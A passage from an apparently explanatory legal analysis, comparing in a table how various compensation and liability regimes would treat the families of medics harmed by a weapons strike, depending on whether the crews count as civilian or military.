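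| Regime | Does payment require a breach? | What the medics' families could get | Individual blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing state responsibility | Yes, and the original strike was one | Only what their government claims and passes on | Left to other proceedings |
| War torts, 2016 version | Yes, but not proof of carelessness | Compensation, if states create the tribunal | A separate criminal trial remains possible |
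| War torts, 2022 version | No | Nothing for lawful harm, because the crews are not civilians | A separate criminal trial remains possible |
| A rule like the one for satellites | No, only proof that the weapon caused the harm | Compensation through their government | Not examined |
| War hazards compensation | No | Nothing, because the crews are not civilians | Not examined |
| Voluntary payment | No | Whatever the attacking state offers | Usually none |
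| Notice to legislators | No payment involved | Nothing | Questioning may reveal who ignored a warning |

If the crews are civilian, the 2022 version of war torts and the war hazards scheme would both pay, even for the mistake made in smoke despite due care. If they are military, the only scheme in the table that would guarantee payment for that mistake is a rule like the one for satellites, which no state has proposed for weapons.
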